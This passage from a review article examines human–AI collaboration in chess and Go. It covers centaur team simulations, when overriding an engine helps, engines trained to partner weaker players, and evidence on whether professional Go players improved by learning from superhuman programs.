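At 15 plies, the expert would have scored 0.942 against the same opponent if it had played its own moves. As a manager, it scored no higher than 0.501 at any depth. Having to choose between two moves that might both be bad doesn't fully explain the gap, because the oracle faced the same restriction.

Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute the rest to the "curse of knowledge". The expert evaluates each move as if it were playing the rest of the game itself. Suppose one move leads to a sharp position that the expert would win 90% of the time but the team only 40%, and another move leads to a simple position that the expert would win 70% of the time and the team 60%. The expert picks the sharp position, although the simple one is better for the team. A deeper search helps the expert estimate its own chances more accurately, but this is of little use to the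 team.

In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues trained a network on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating would move and how their games would end. They then compared two ways to advise a player on a single move. One recommends Stockfish's first choice, and the other recommends the move with the best predicted result if someone of the player's rating continues the game. In simulations, the advice based on rating was more than two percentage points better than Stockfish's choice for players rated 800, but only about 0.3 points better for players rated 2400.

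Twenty club players then played 600 games from positions that the experimenters had chosen because the network predicted a gap of at least 20 points. Some games began after Stockfish's move, some after the tailored move and some after a typical human move. Players rated under 2000 did significantly better after the tailored move than after Stockfish's. Stronger players did equally well after either, although the network had predicted a large gap for them too. Because the positions were selected this way, the results exaggerate how much tailored advice would help in an ordinary game, but they confirm that the objectively best move is not always the best choice for the player who has to continue the game.

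As advice became more frequent in the simulations, Stockfish's moves eventually became the better choice, because the engine was also making many of the later moves. The tailored moves were better only when advice covered up to about 5% of moves for players rated 2400, and up to about half of moves for players rated 800.

### What the trained manager learned

Freestyle players often had rules for when to distrust an engine. Alvin Alcala, for example, believed that engines misunderstood closed centres. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for similar rules in the trained manager's choices. The manager chose Maia somewhat later in the game on average (ply 50 rather than 39) and when the opponent had fewer pieces left. But the differences were small for every feature they tested, including material, pawn structure and the king's freedom to move.

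The features contained some useful information in combination. A second network, which received only these features and learned to copy the manager's choices, brought the team's score to 0.47. A simple weighted sum of the features failed because the resulting manager chose the same partner in every position. If real partners' strengths depend on similarly complex combinations of features, a person could learn to recognise those strengths through experience and still be unable to explain them.

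The network also attended more to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to others, although nobody had taught it how the pieces move. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that managing a team requires at least some knowledge of the game. This qualifies the finding by Krakowski and colleagues that ordinary chess ratings hardly predicted centaur results, but the evidence is indirect because attention patterns do not show whether the network needed the information it attended to.

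### What happened as Leela grew stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein next paired the same Maia with three successively stronger versions of Leela. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored about half the points. The expert manager was Stockfish 14, searching 15 plies deep.

With the first of these Leelas, both the expert and the trained manager still achieved synergy, and the expert now did better. With the two stronger Leelas, neither manager improved on Leela playing alone. The oracle still did, but by a smaller margin.

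The oracle rarely picked the weaker partner's move, especially in the most unequal teams. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that Maia could still make a few very valuable contributions, which the other managers could not find among the many positions where Leela's move was better. The trained manager also had few useful examples to learn from in these teams, so more training might have helped it. But the oracle can also profit from lucky playouts in unequal teams, so some of the remaining gain may not have come from Maia's judgement.

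*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) provides separate evidence that a few decisions can matter far more than the rest. In games between two equally weak engines, one received a single move from a much stronger engine. Its average score stayed at about 0.51 when the move came at a random point, but rose to about 0.71 when the stronger engine chose the moment well. The stronger engine was strong enough to recognise a critical moment by comparing its own move with the weak engine's likely move. In a centaur with a superhuman engine, the person is the weaker partner and can't identify critical moments this way.

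The simulation also left out most of what centaurs did. Maia could not play out a line on the board, compare several engines or prepare an opening for a particular opponent. It proposed one move and could not revise it after seeing Leela's. Within the team, Maia preferred captures, checks and castling more than Leela did, as human players tend to. But no person took part, and in the near-equal team the "strong" engine was weaker than a good club player.

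Both programs have improved since. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that their new Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of the moves in a large set of online blitz games, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia. The same network design added more than 100 rating points to Leela, which later won major engine tournaments ahead of Stockfish. A new version of the experiment could therefore imitate a person more faithfully, but the gap in strength between the partners would be even wider if it used the best available engine.

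### When overriding pays

How often overrides are correct depends partly on the engine, so a person's help can turn into harm even if the person's judgement stays the same. Let e be the share of the engine's first choices that are errors. Let c be the share of those errors that the person catches and corrects, and f the share of good moves that the person wrongly overrides. If a corrected error gains as much as a spoiled good move loses, overriding helps when

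c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose a person catches 40% of the engine's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its good moves. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Engine's error rate | Moves improved | Moves spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0% | 2.4% | +5.6 points |
| 7% | 2.8% | 2.8% | about 0 |
| 5% | 2.0% | 2.85% | −0.85 points |

The break-even error rate is f/(c + f), or 0.03/0.43, just under 7%. About 77% of this person's overrides are correct when the engine errs 20% of the time, but only 41% are correct when it errs 5% of the time.

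The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

- **Equal stakes.** If correcting an error gains three times as much as spoiling a good move loses, the break-even rate falls to 2.4%. This could easily happen in chess, where a person may replace the engine's choice with another move that also draws.
- **A constant catch rate.** A better engine's remaining errors are probably harder to spot. If the person catches only 10% of them, the break-even rate rises to 23%.
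- **A constant rate of wrong overrides.** A person who wrongly overrides only 0.5% of good moves, and still catches 40% of errors, helps until the engine's error rate falls to 1.2%.

A person can therefore remain useful with a very good engine by overriding it rarely, but only if the few overrides are well chosen.

Wrong overrides can be much more common than 3%. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive with the help of a model that was right 90% of the time, but they were right only 76% of the time. The task has only two possible answers, so every override either corrects an error or creates one, and the equal-stakes assumption holds exactly. To end up at 76%, the participants must have rejected at least about 16% of the model's correct answers (0.14/0.90), and more if they caught any of its errors.

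How often a person catches the machine's errors can also depend on how they work with it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and people adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not. Someone who forms an opinion before seeing the engine's move may therefore catch more errors than someone who sees the move first. In the simulation, Maia always formed its opinions independently, but the managers still could not use them once Leela was much stronger.

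*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a theoretical model with a similar limit. In the model, a person with AI help can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone only while the AI is good enough to help but not good enough to replace the person. This range narrows as the overlap between the person and the AI grows. In the override calculation, a person who makes the same mistakes as the engine has a low catch rate, regardless of the person's overall strength.

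### Engines trained to be good partners

One can make the engine easier for a weaker partner to work with instead of improving the manager. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two forms of team chess. In the tag-team version, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two cannot consult. In hand-and-brain chess, which is also popular among human players, the "brain" names a type of piece and the "hand" then chooses a move with a piece of that type. The weak partner in both was a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100.

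The researchers built three kinds of engine to serve as the strong partner. The first looked two plies ahead, considered every possible outcome of the coin tosses, and picked the move with the best average result. The second searched the continuations that Maia rated as likely. The third was a copy of Leela trained further on games played by such mixed teams.

All three engines, when paired with Maia, beat a team of Leela and Maia in both forms of the game. The two-ply engine scored 66.5% in the tag-team games, and the one that searched Maia's continuations scored 60% at hand-and-brain. Yet in ordinary chess all three were far weaker than Leela, scoring between 0.5% and 14% against it. Nakamura has described making a similar trade-off when he plays as the brain with a weaker hand, often picking a move that suits his partner over the best one.

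In the tag-team games, the two-ply engine gave up an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances per move, compared with Leela's 1.16. But its weak partner gave up only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's weak partner gave up 4.21. Compared with Leela's team, the two-ply engine's team therefore lost 0.21 points more per engine move but 0.84 points less per move by the weak partner.

Some of that gain came from the engines setting traps for the other team's weak player rather than helping their own. They would lose that part of their advantage against an opponent without a weak member. Hamade and colleagues also compared the mixed teams only with each other, not with Leela playing every move. Their results show that an engine can lose less when it has to share the game with a weaker player, but not that the team plays better than the engine would alone.

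The engines played fairly well with unfamiliar partners as long as those partners played in a human-like way. The researchers paired the two-ply engine with models of 23 individual players, using only a generic Maia to predict their moves. The engine's median score against Leela's team was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23. But when the researchers replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of similar strength, engines designed for Maia lost, so knowing a partner's rating was not enough without a good model of the partner's style.

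The approach has since spread beyond chess. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a language model trained to share its reasoning with a weaker model. In tests where the two alternated reasoning steps, the stronger model lost hardly any accuracy. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues limit the options a person can choose from, so that the system controls how much the person can change. They report that this can produce synergy in tasks with a series of decisions, without requiring people to judge when to trust the machine.

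Hamade and colleagues tested their engines only with simulated partners. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 club players play hand-and-brain chess with a program, but it was an ordinary Maia at a strength of 1500, not trained as a partner. Before every move, the player chose whether to be the hand or the brain. The teams won 13 games, drew four and lost four against programs rated close to the human player. The study included no games without a partner for comparison, so the results do not show how much Maia helped.

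The players switched roles on about a third of their turns. They made worse moves after switching, with an expected loss about 29% higher than when they kept their role. Switching may have disrupted their plans, or they may have switched when they were already unsure what to do. On average, they rated their trust in the program at 3 out of 6. They did not know its strength and could communicate with it only by choosing a piece or a move. One player became convinced that the program was deliberately making worse moves as the game went on.

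## Professional Go players' moves before and after AlphaGo

In the centaur tournaments and the simulations with Maia, a person or a stand-in for one shared decisions with an engine. Professional Go players can study with a program between games but may not consult one during play, so changes in the quality of their moves can show learning but not synergy.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Black moves first, so White receives extra points called komi, now usually 6.5 or 7.5. A professional game lasts a little over 200 moves on average.

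### AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol

Before AlphaGo, Go programs played at the level of amateurs. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, expected to win all five games when he met AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. He lost 4–1, winning only the fourth game. The 37th move of the second game, played by AlphaGo, became famous because it broke with the habits of human play. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that AlphaGo had put the chance of a person choosing that move at 1 in 10,000.

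A later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. Beheim (2025) notes in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while no person has exceeded 3,900. Taken literally, that gap means the best human player would win about one game in 1,600, although AlphaGo Zero's rating is based on games between programs.

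Lee said after the match, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more." Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost five private games to the program months earlier, and his ranking then rose sharply, according to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*. One player's ranking can rise for many reasons, so researchers examined the records of professional games.

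### How Shin and colleagues graded the moves

The longest comparison is by Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They took professional games from 1950 to 2021 and graded the first 60 moves of each, 30 by either player, for a total of about 5.86 million moves. The grader was KataGo, a free superhuman program. For every position, KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations, chose its own move, and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one in the game. The score for a move was

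decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's choice − win rate after the player's move)

Suppose KataGo gives Black a 54% chance of winning after KataGo's choice of move and 51.5% after the move Black played. The gap is 2.5 percentage points, so Black's move scores 97.5. A move that matches KataGo's choice scores 100.

Like the expert manager in the chess simulation, KataGo evaluates each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so its score doesn't account for how hard the move is for a person to follow up.

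Shin and colleagues then estimated how decision quality changed from year to year and month to month by comparing players with themselves at other times. The arrival of a stronger generation therefore could not by itself produce a rise.

The quality of professionals' moves stayed nearly flat from 1950 to 2016. This surprised the researchers, who had expected professionals to improve as knowledge accumulated. They point out one exception in the first ten moves, where quality seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen back. They suggest that players may have found better openings but dropped them without recognising their value. After 2016 and 2017, quality rose clearly and stayed higher until the data ended in 2021.

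### Novel moves

The same study examined whether players had become more inventive. It defined a game's novel move as the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. If the first nine moves of a game had occurred in an earlier game but the first ten had not, the tenth move was novel. The novelty score was 60 minus that move's number (50 in this example), so an earlier departure from known play scored higher.

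Novelty scores rose sharply after AlphaGo, although they should fall over time because every new game adds to the stock of known sequences. Shin and colleagues compared the decision quality of novel and other moves before and after superhuman programs arrived, controlling for the player and the move number. The table shows their estimates in percentage points of win rate, relative to non-novel moves before AlphaGo.

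| Type of move | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not novel | 0 | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| Novel | −0.608 | +0.505 | 1.113 |
| Shortfall of novel moves | 0.608 | 0.093 | – |

Before AlphaGo, professional players' novel moves were about 0.61 points worse than their familiar ones. Afterwards, they were only 0.09 points worse. Novel moves had improved more than familiar ones but were still slightly worse, so these estimates don't support Scientific American's report that novel moves had come to contribute more to decision quality.

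The regression gives little direct support to the idea, suggested by the study's title, that AI improved decisions through novelty. Each game has at most one novel move among the 60 that KataGo graded, so the extra improvement of 0.515 points applies to about one move in 60. Spread over all moves, it comes to less than 0.01 points, compared with a general improvement of about 0.6. Novel moves could have mattered more by leading to positions that players then handled better, but the comparison does not test this. The researchers write that novelty "may have improved" decisions and leave the causal chain for later work.

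Novelty can also rise without players becoming more inventive. Suppose players choose evenly among three reasonable moves at each turn. They will typically reach a new sequence after six or seven further moves in an opening with 1,000 earlier games, but after about two in an opening with only ten. If professionals switched from a common opening to a rarely played one that a program recommended, their games would reach new sequences about four moves sooner, even if they varied their play no more than before.

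Beheim looked at openings over a much longer period, using 118,348 games that people played against each other from 1600 to 2024. He measured how far the mix of first and second moves changed from one period to the next. The rate of change spiked sharply in 2018, but in the most recent years it had returned to its level before AlphaGo. Moves three to five followed a similar pattern. The main families of openings stayed the same, and the change was modest compared with that of the early twentieth century, when players replaced most of the openings of feudal Japan.

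The two findings are compatible. Shin and colleagues counted any departure from a known sequence, however small, while Beheim counted changes in the broad choice of opening. Players could have kept their usual first moves and changed what came next. AlphaGo Zero had also found many of the traditional human openings by itself, so players had less to change than some professionals expected.

### Did the players just memorise?

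Shin and colleagues ran several tests of whether players had simply learned the programs' moves by heart.

They first removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves also improved after AlphaGo, so players cannot have improved only by copying KataGo's top choices. But players could have copied another program, or learned a move that KataGo ranks a close second. Early in a game, many moves are often nearly equal in value, and a memorised one would then count as different from KataGo's.

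The researchers also divided the 60 moves into blocks of ten. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the database, so players could not have memorised the best move for the whole-board position. Yet quality rose in moves 21 to 50 as well as in the first 20. Memorising complete opening sequences therefore cannot fully explain the improvement.

In the third test, the researchers examined the moves players made immediately after an opponent first deviated from KataGo's choices, when a player following a memorised line could no longer rely on it. These moves had also improved, so players were doing more than repeating one main line, although they may also have studied the replies to common deviations.

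Novel moves came earlier even among those that differed from KataGo's first choice, so direct copying of those choices cannot explain the whole rise in novelty. The researchers also had a program play against itself, added 600,000 of its moves to the database, and dated them just before superhuman AI arrived, so that any sequence professionals had copied from these games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

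That last test rules out copying from a common stock of program games, but not from each player's private analysis. At 60 moves a game, 600,000 moves amount to about 10,000 games. Games of Go diverge so quickly that a sample of this size would miss most of the variations professionals might have explored with a program at home.

### Memorised corners

In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player, tuesdaybornwhale, raises a more basic objection. Early play in Go takes place mostly in the corners and along the sides. Players memorise standard sequences for one corner, called joseki, and combine them, so the whole board can be new even when every part of it is familiar.

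In a practice game described on the blog, the play was new from move 7 when compared with an online database of 80,000 games. Yet by move 36, both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. On this account, the tests based on later moves and on an opponent's deviations miss the kind of memorisation that Go players use. The blogger estimates that a tournament game requires only five to ten real decisions before move 60.

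The objection is convincing against those tests. A better test would compare positions by the arrangement of stones in each corner, and measure improvement only where the local arrangement was also new. None of the studies here did this.

A player who has memorised a joseki, a standard corner sequence, still has to decide whether it suits the rest of the board and when to break it off to play elsewhere. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, says the real lesson of the programs was that any standard sequence can stop early if the rest of the board justifies it. Players who had absorbed that idea would improve even in corners they knew by heart. The move grades don't show whether players improved through this kind of judgement or through better memory.

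The blogger also argues that human play has not improved after move 60, where most games are decided, and cites an earlier study as evidence. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) graded 1.36 million moves from complete games between Korean professionals and found improvement early in the game but none later. But the study numbered each player's moves separately, and the improvement lasted until a player's 50th move, which is about move 100 of the game, or nearly halfway through. Play therefore improved well beyond the 60 moves that the 2023 study examined, and beyond the stage where the blogger describes professionals as playing on autopilot.

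After that point, the curve from before the programs overlaps the curve from after them. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that middle-game positions may be too complex, and vary too much between games, for players to carry lessons over. Some improvement in later moves could also have gone undetected, because even a poor move may barely change the win rate once one side has a 95% chance of winning.

### Was AlphaGo the cause?

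Comparing moves before and after one date cannot separate the effect of the event from the effects of other changes at about the same time. All professionals knew about AlphaGo's victory, so the 2023 study had no unaffected group to compare them with. It also treated the events of 2016 and 2017 together as the arrival of superhuman AI, although these included both AlphaGo's match and the release of programs anyone could use.

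Online play, game databases and video lessons also changed how professionals trained, but they are poor explanations for the improvement after 2016 because they spread over the previous two decades, when decision quality hardly changed. Renewed effort is harder to rule out, since Lee's remark suggests that defeat made some players study more, and they might have improved even if they had learned nothing from the programs' moves.

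The 2021 study helps separate these possibilities because it distinguished AlphaGo's victory from the release of a program that professionals could use. DeepMind published AlphaGo's games and described its methods but did not release the program. In October 2017, the free program Leela Zero (a Go program, not the chess engine Leela) gave professionals win rates and expected continuations for any position they entered. Shin, Kim and Kim found hardly any improvement in the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and that release, and a marked improvement afterwards. If shock or renewed effort had been enough, the improvement should have started sooner. Some of the delay may be the time it takes to learn, so the dates alone do not prove that access to the programs was decisive.

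The researchers used professionals in military service as a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and professionals on a military base have little chance to use a powerful computer. Players with access to programs improved significantly in most months after Leela Zero appeared, while those who had been without access for at least six months showed no significant improvement except in April 2018. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, treat this as evidence that the programs caused the gain.

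The comparison with soldiers is the best evidence of causation in these studies, but the soldiers differed from other players in more than their lack of access to a Go program. They could play in a tournament at most once a month and had less contact with other professionals, who were by then passing on what they had learned from the programs. Because the soldiers played so few games, their monthly averages were also imprecise, and a real improvement might not have reached statistical significance. The comparison supports the view that players needed exposure to the new methods to benefit, but it cannot show how much they learned from the programs and how much from one another.

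### A second judge and a later date

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, using Leela Zero instead of KataGo to grade moves. They graded the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019, or 749,190 moves. They dated the start of the AI period to February 2017, when an update to Leela, another Go program, gave the public a method like AlphaGo's.

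Before that date, players' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than Leela Zero's choices. Afterwards the gap was 0.756 points, or about 31%, smaller. Players also matched the program's first choice more often and made fewer errors of ten points or more.

The improvement was gradual. Choi and colleagues estimated that quality had been rising by 0.007 points a quarter before February 2017, and that this quarterly rate increased by 0.116 points afterwards. Their model implies a gain of 0.22 points in the first full quarter and about 1.45 by the end of 2019. Professionals learning from a new tool would be expected to improve gradually, whereas a sudden change in the kind of games in the database would more likely have produced a single jump.

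The researchers had no clean control group either, which they acknowledged. They compared players under 27 with older ones, assuming that the younger players used the programs more. The two groups had been similar and stable before 2017, and the younger players then improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than the older ones. This difference understates the programs' effect if older players used them too, but overstates it if younger players also benefited from something else at the time, such as better coaching.

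Grading moves with a different program reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it. Professionals studied with both Leela Zero and KataGo, and both programs learned mainly by playing against themselves, so the programs may share preferences that players have picked up. Brinkmann and colleagues describe a steep rise since 2017 in how often professionals choose the same moves as such programs, so the bias could affect many moves.

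### How much stronger did players become?

A gain of 0.6 percentage points a move adds up to roughly one point of territory over a player's 30 moves in the opening. On an empty board, tuesdaybornwhale's computer gives White a 60% chance of winning with komi of 7.5 and 44% with 6.5, so one point is worth about 16 percentage points. At that rate, 0.6 percentage points equal about 0.04 points of territory. This is only a rough guide because the value of a point varies with the position. One point can decide a close game between professionals, but the gap between professionals and the programs is much larger.

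Choi and colleagues found that better opening moves were associated with winning, which shows that the grades measure something useful. But professionals' results against one another cannot confirm that the whole group has improved, because they win half their games on average even when they all improve together. Measuring the group's progress would require an opponent whose strength has not changed.

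In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the second by 4½ points after 290 moves and nearly five hours. This made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다* (Cheon, 2026). Two days later he won the third game by 11½ points.

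Morse told Lantz that FineArt, another superhuman program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals with the same handicap, but those games allow only a minute a move. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jinseo had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo also could not calculate during his turns, and Morse believed that its settings for handicap games made it less aggressive than usual.

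The second game shows why memorisation and skill are hard to separate. KataGo entered one of the longest and most complicated joseki in Go, which filled most of a corner. Shin Jinseo answered correctly throughout because, by Morse's account, he had learned the replies from KataGo. Those memorised replies helped him keep his lead. He then held his own without the program's help in a fight late in the middle game, a stage where the 2021 study had found no improvement among professionals.

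Nobody played a comparable match against KataGo before 2017, so this result cannot show how much professionals have improved since. The sponsors plan to hold a match every year and to make KataGo stronger as the series goes on, which would again leave professionals without a fixed opponent.

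## How players learn from superhuman programs

Professional Go players' moves hardly improved in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They improved markedly once players could run a superhuman program themselves. Watching a much stronger player was therefore not enough, at least in that time. Later studies in Go and chess help show what else learners need and when a program's help hinders learning.

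### Evaluations as well as moves

After AlphaGo's match, professionals had only its moves to study, so they discussed the purpose of each move and guessed how the program would have continued. Leela Zero later showed them several candidate moves in any position, with a win rate and an expected continuation for each.

Shin, Kim and Kim describe this as a change from observing an AI's actions to observing its reasoning. In their account, a player must learn both to evaluate a position and to choose a move based on that evaluation. A game record shows only the move played, so the player must guess at both steps. Leela Zero's win rates and continuations gave separate information about each step.

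"Reasoning" may be too generous a word, because the program gave no reasons. A player can see from a low win rate that a move is bad, and the continuation may show how an opponent would exploit it, but the player still has to work out the general lesson. Players could also test their own ideas with Leela Zero and get an immediate answer. Shin Jinseo said in an interview quoted by Choi and colleagues that understanding the win rate of each move was his new way of learning. Players gained all these features at once, so the timing of their improvement cannot show which mattered most.

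Choi and colleagues found that players improved from February 2017 on, eight months before Leela Zero appeared. Their model implies that the gain was still below 0.5 percentage points a move when Leela Zero was released in October, and that it averaged only about 0.1 points over the 19 months between AlphaGo's match and that release. Such a small average is consistent with Shin, Kim and Kim's result, so the two studies disagree less than the February date suggests.

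The program's strength mattered too. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program rated just under 2,000 when the best human players were rated about 3,800. They also discuss a study by Gaessler and Piezunka of early chess computers, which players in Western Europe could use from 1977 but Soviet players only from 1989. Those computers were weaker than the best players and helped only people who were weaker than the computers.

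### Who improved, and at what stage

In a 2025 study in the *Strategic Management Journal*, Choi and colleagues found that the youngest third of professionals improved by 0.34 points a move more than the oldest third, and the middle third by 0.25 points more than the oldest. Chinese and South Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had less exposure to the programs. Japan hosted no AlphaGo match, and an expert told the researchers that people there regard Go partly as an art form, which may have slowed adoption. Age and nationality are only rough stand-ins for use of the programs, since nobody recorded how much each player studied with them.

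Weaker professionals gained slightly more than stronger ones. The gap between players' moves and the program's choices shrank by up to 49% for the bottom fifth of players and by up to 45% for the top tenth. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* likewise finds that AI narrowed differences in ability between professional shogi (Japanese chess) players of the same age. Its results also suggest that AI led players to retire earlier.

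The younger Go players' advantage was largest in the opening. They improved by 0.203 points a move more than older players over the first 30 moves of a game, but by only 0.050 points more over the first 180. The opening accounts for 0.034 points of that 180-move average, because it makes up a sixth of the moves. The rest implies a further advantage of about 0.02 points a move after the opening, a tenth of the opening effect.

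Choi and colleagues suggest that players had the most to learn in the opening because it is the most uncertain stage, and positions become easier to evaluate as the board fills. Shin, Kim and Kim's figures do not fit this explanation well, because professionals were furthest behind the program between their own 31st and 60th moves, yet their play did not improve after the 50th. Shin, Kim and Kim's explanation, that middle-game positions vary too much for lessons to carry over, fits better.

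Better openings explain only part of younger players' improvement against older ones. Younger players won 53.1% of these games in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for rank and other factors, Choi and colleagues put the gain at 2.4 percentage points. Better play in the first 30 moves accounted for about 19% of that gain. The rest may have come from later moves, or from changes in the younger players unrelated to AI.

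### More complicated positions

Professionals now also play different kinds of positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examined professional games from 1980 to 2026. The researchers used KataGo to estimate which player would end up controlling each point, then repeatedly added a stone at a random point and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas had prospects that changed together. They combined these links into a network and used its largest eigenvalue to measure "strategic tension". Tension is high when many unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, so that one move can affect several fights.

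Tension was higher in professional games after 2016 than in those from 2000 to 2015, and close to the level in Leela Zero's games. But the rise began around 2008, so AlphaGo can at most have accelerated it. Cerioli and colleagues note that the first fairly strong Go programs, including an early Crazy Stone, appeared around then. Those programs were still far weaker than professionals, though, and Choi and colleagues found no benefit even from the 2015 version of Crazy Stone.

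Random moves and beginners' games both produced more tension than professional play, so high tension alone is not a sign of skill. In balanced positions, professionals' error rates still rose steadily through the late middle game, while those of a mixed group of tournament programs stayed low. The study therefore shows that professionals enter more complicated positions, but not that AI taught them to handle the complexity.

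Professionals may still have improved in the middle game despite the flat results. If middle-game positions became harder after 2017 and professionals made errors of the same size as before, they must have become better at playing them. Neither study compared errors in equally complicated positions before and after the programs arrived, which would test this.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

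Go professionals had to work out for themselves what a program's output could teach them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and teach them directly to people.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something late in its training that mattered there. For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with inferior lines that it had considered and rejected. They represented a concept as a vector v, a list of weights on the activity of the network's artificial neurons. Leaving aside the trivial answer in which every weight is zero, they looked for

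the smallest ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity after t moves of a rejected one. The condition requires the concept to be at least as present in the chosen line as in the rejected one after every move. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small leaves most weights at zero, so the concept uses few neurons. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

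Most candidate concepts weren't useful beyond a single position, so the researchers tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn them. They chose a version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the best moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Another copy, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

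A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The researchers recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and extracted the main patterns from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently reproduced the concept's vector more accurately than the human patterns did. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both tests.

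One surviving concept involved improving the placement of the pieces to prepare for an unusual sacrifice. In one example, a grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, even though it looked like a free move for Black. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost with the pawn still on h7.

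The four human students were all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study | Change in percentage points |
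|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but results that vary this much across 13 concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than two standard errors from zero unless the individual changes were very uneven.

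What the grandmasters learned is less certain. The study had no control group that studied something else between the two tests. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, but each test had only four per concept, so the second set could easily have been less difficult. The players may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues consider this less likely because grandmasters routinely search for hidden ideas, but they cannot rule it out.

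As in the experiment with programs, some grandmasters could study random positions from AlphaZero's games while others studied the selected concepts. If both groups improved equally, they would have learned something about AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts. Researchers would also need to test the players some months later, or analyze the players' own games, to show that the ideas had become part of their play.

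### Help before and after a move

The grandmasters tried each puzzle before they saw AlphaZero's solution, and an experiment with chess-club members suggests that this order matters. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes the study, by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. It had 216 participants, about half of them aged 18 or younger, according to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*.

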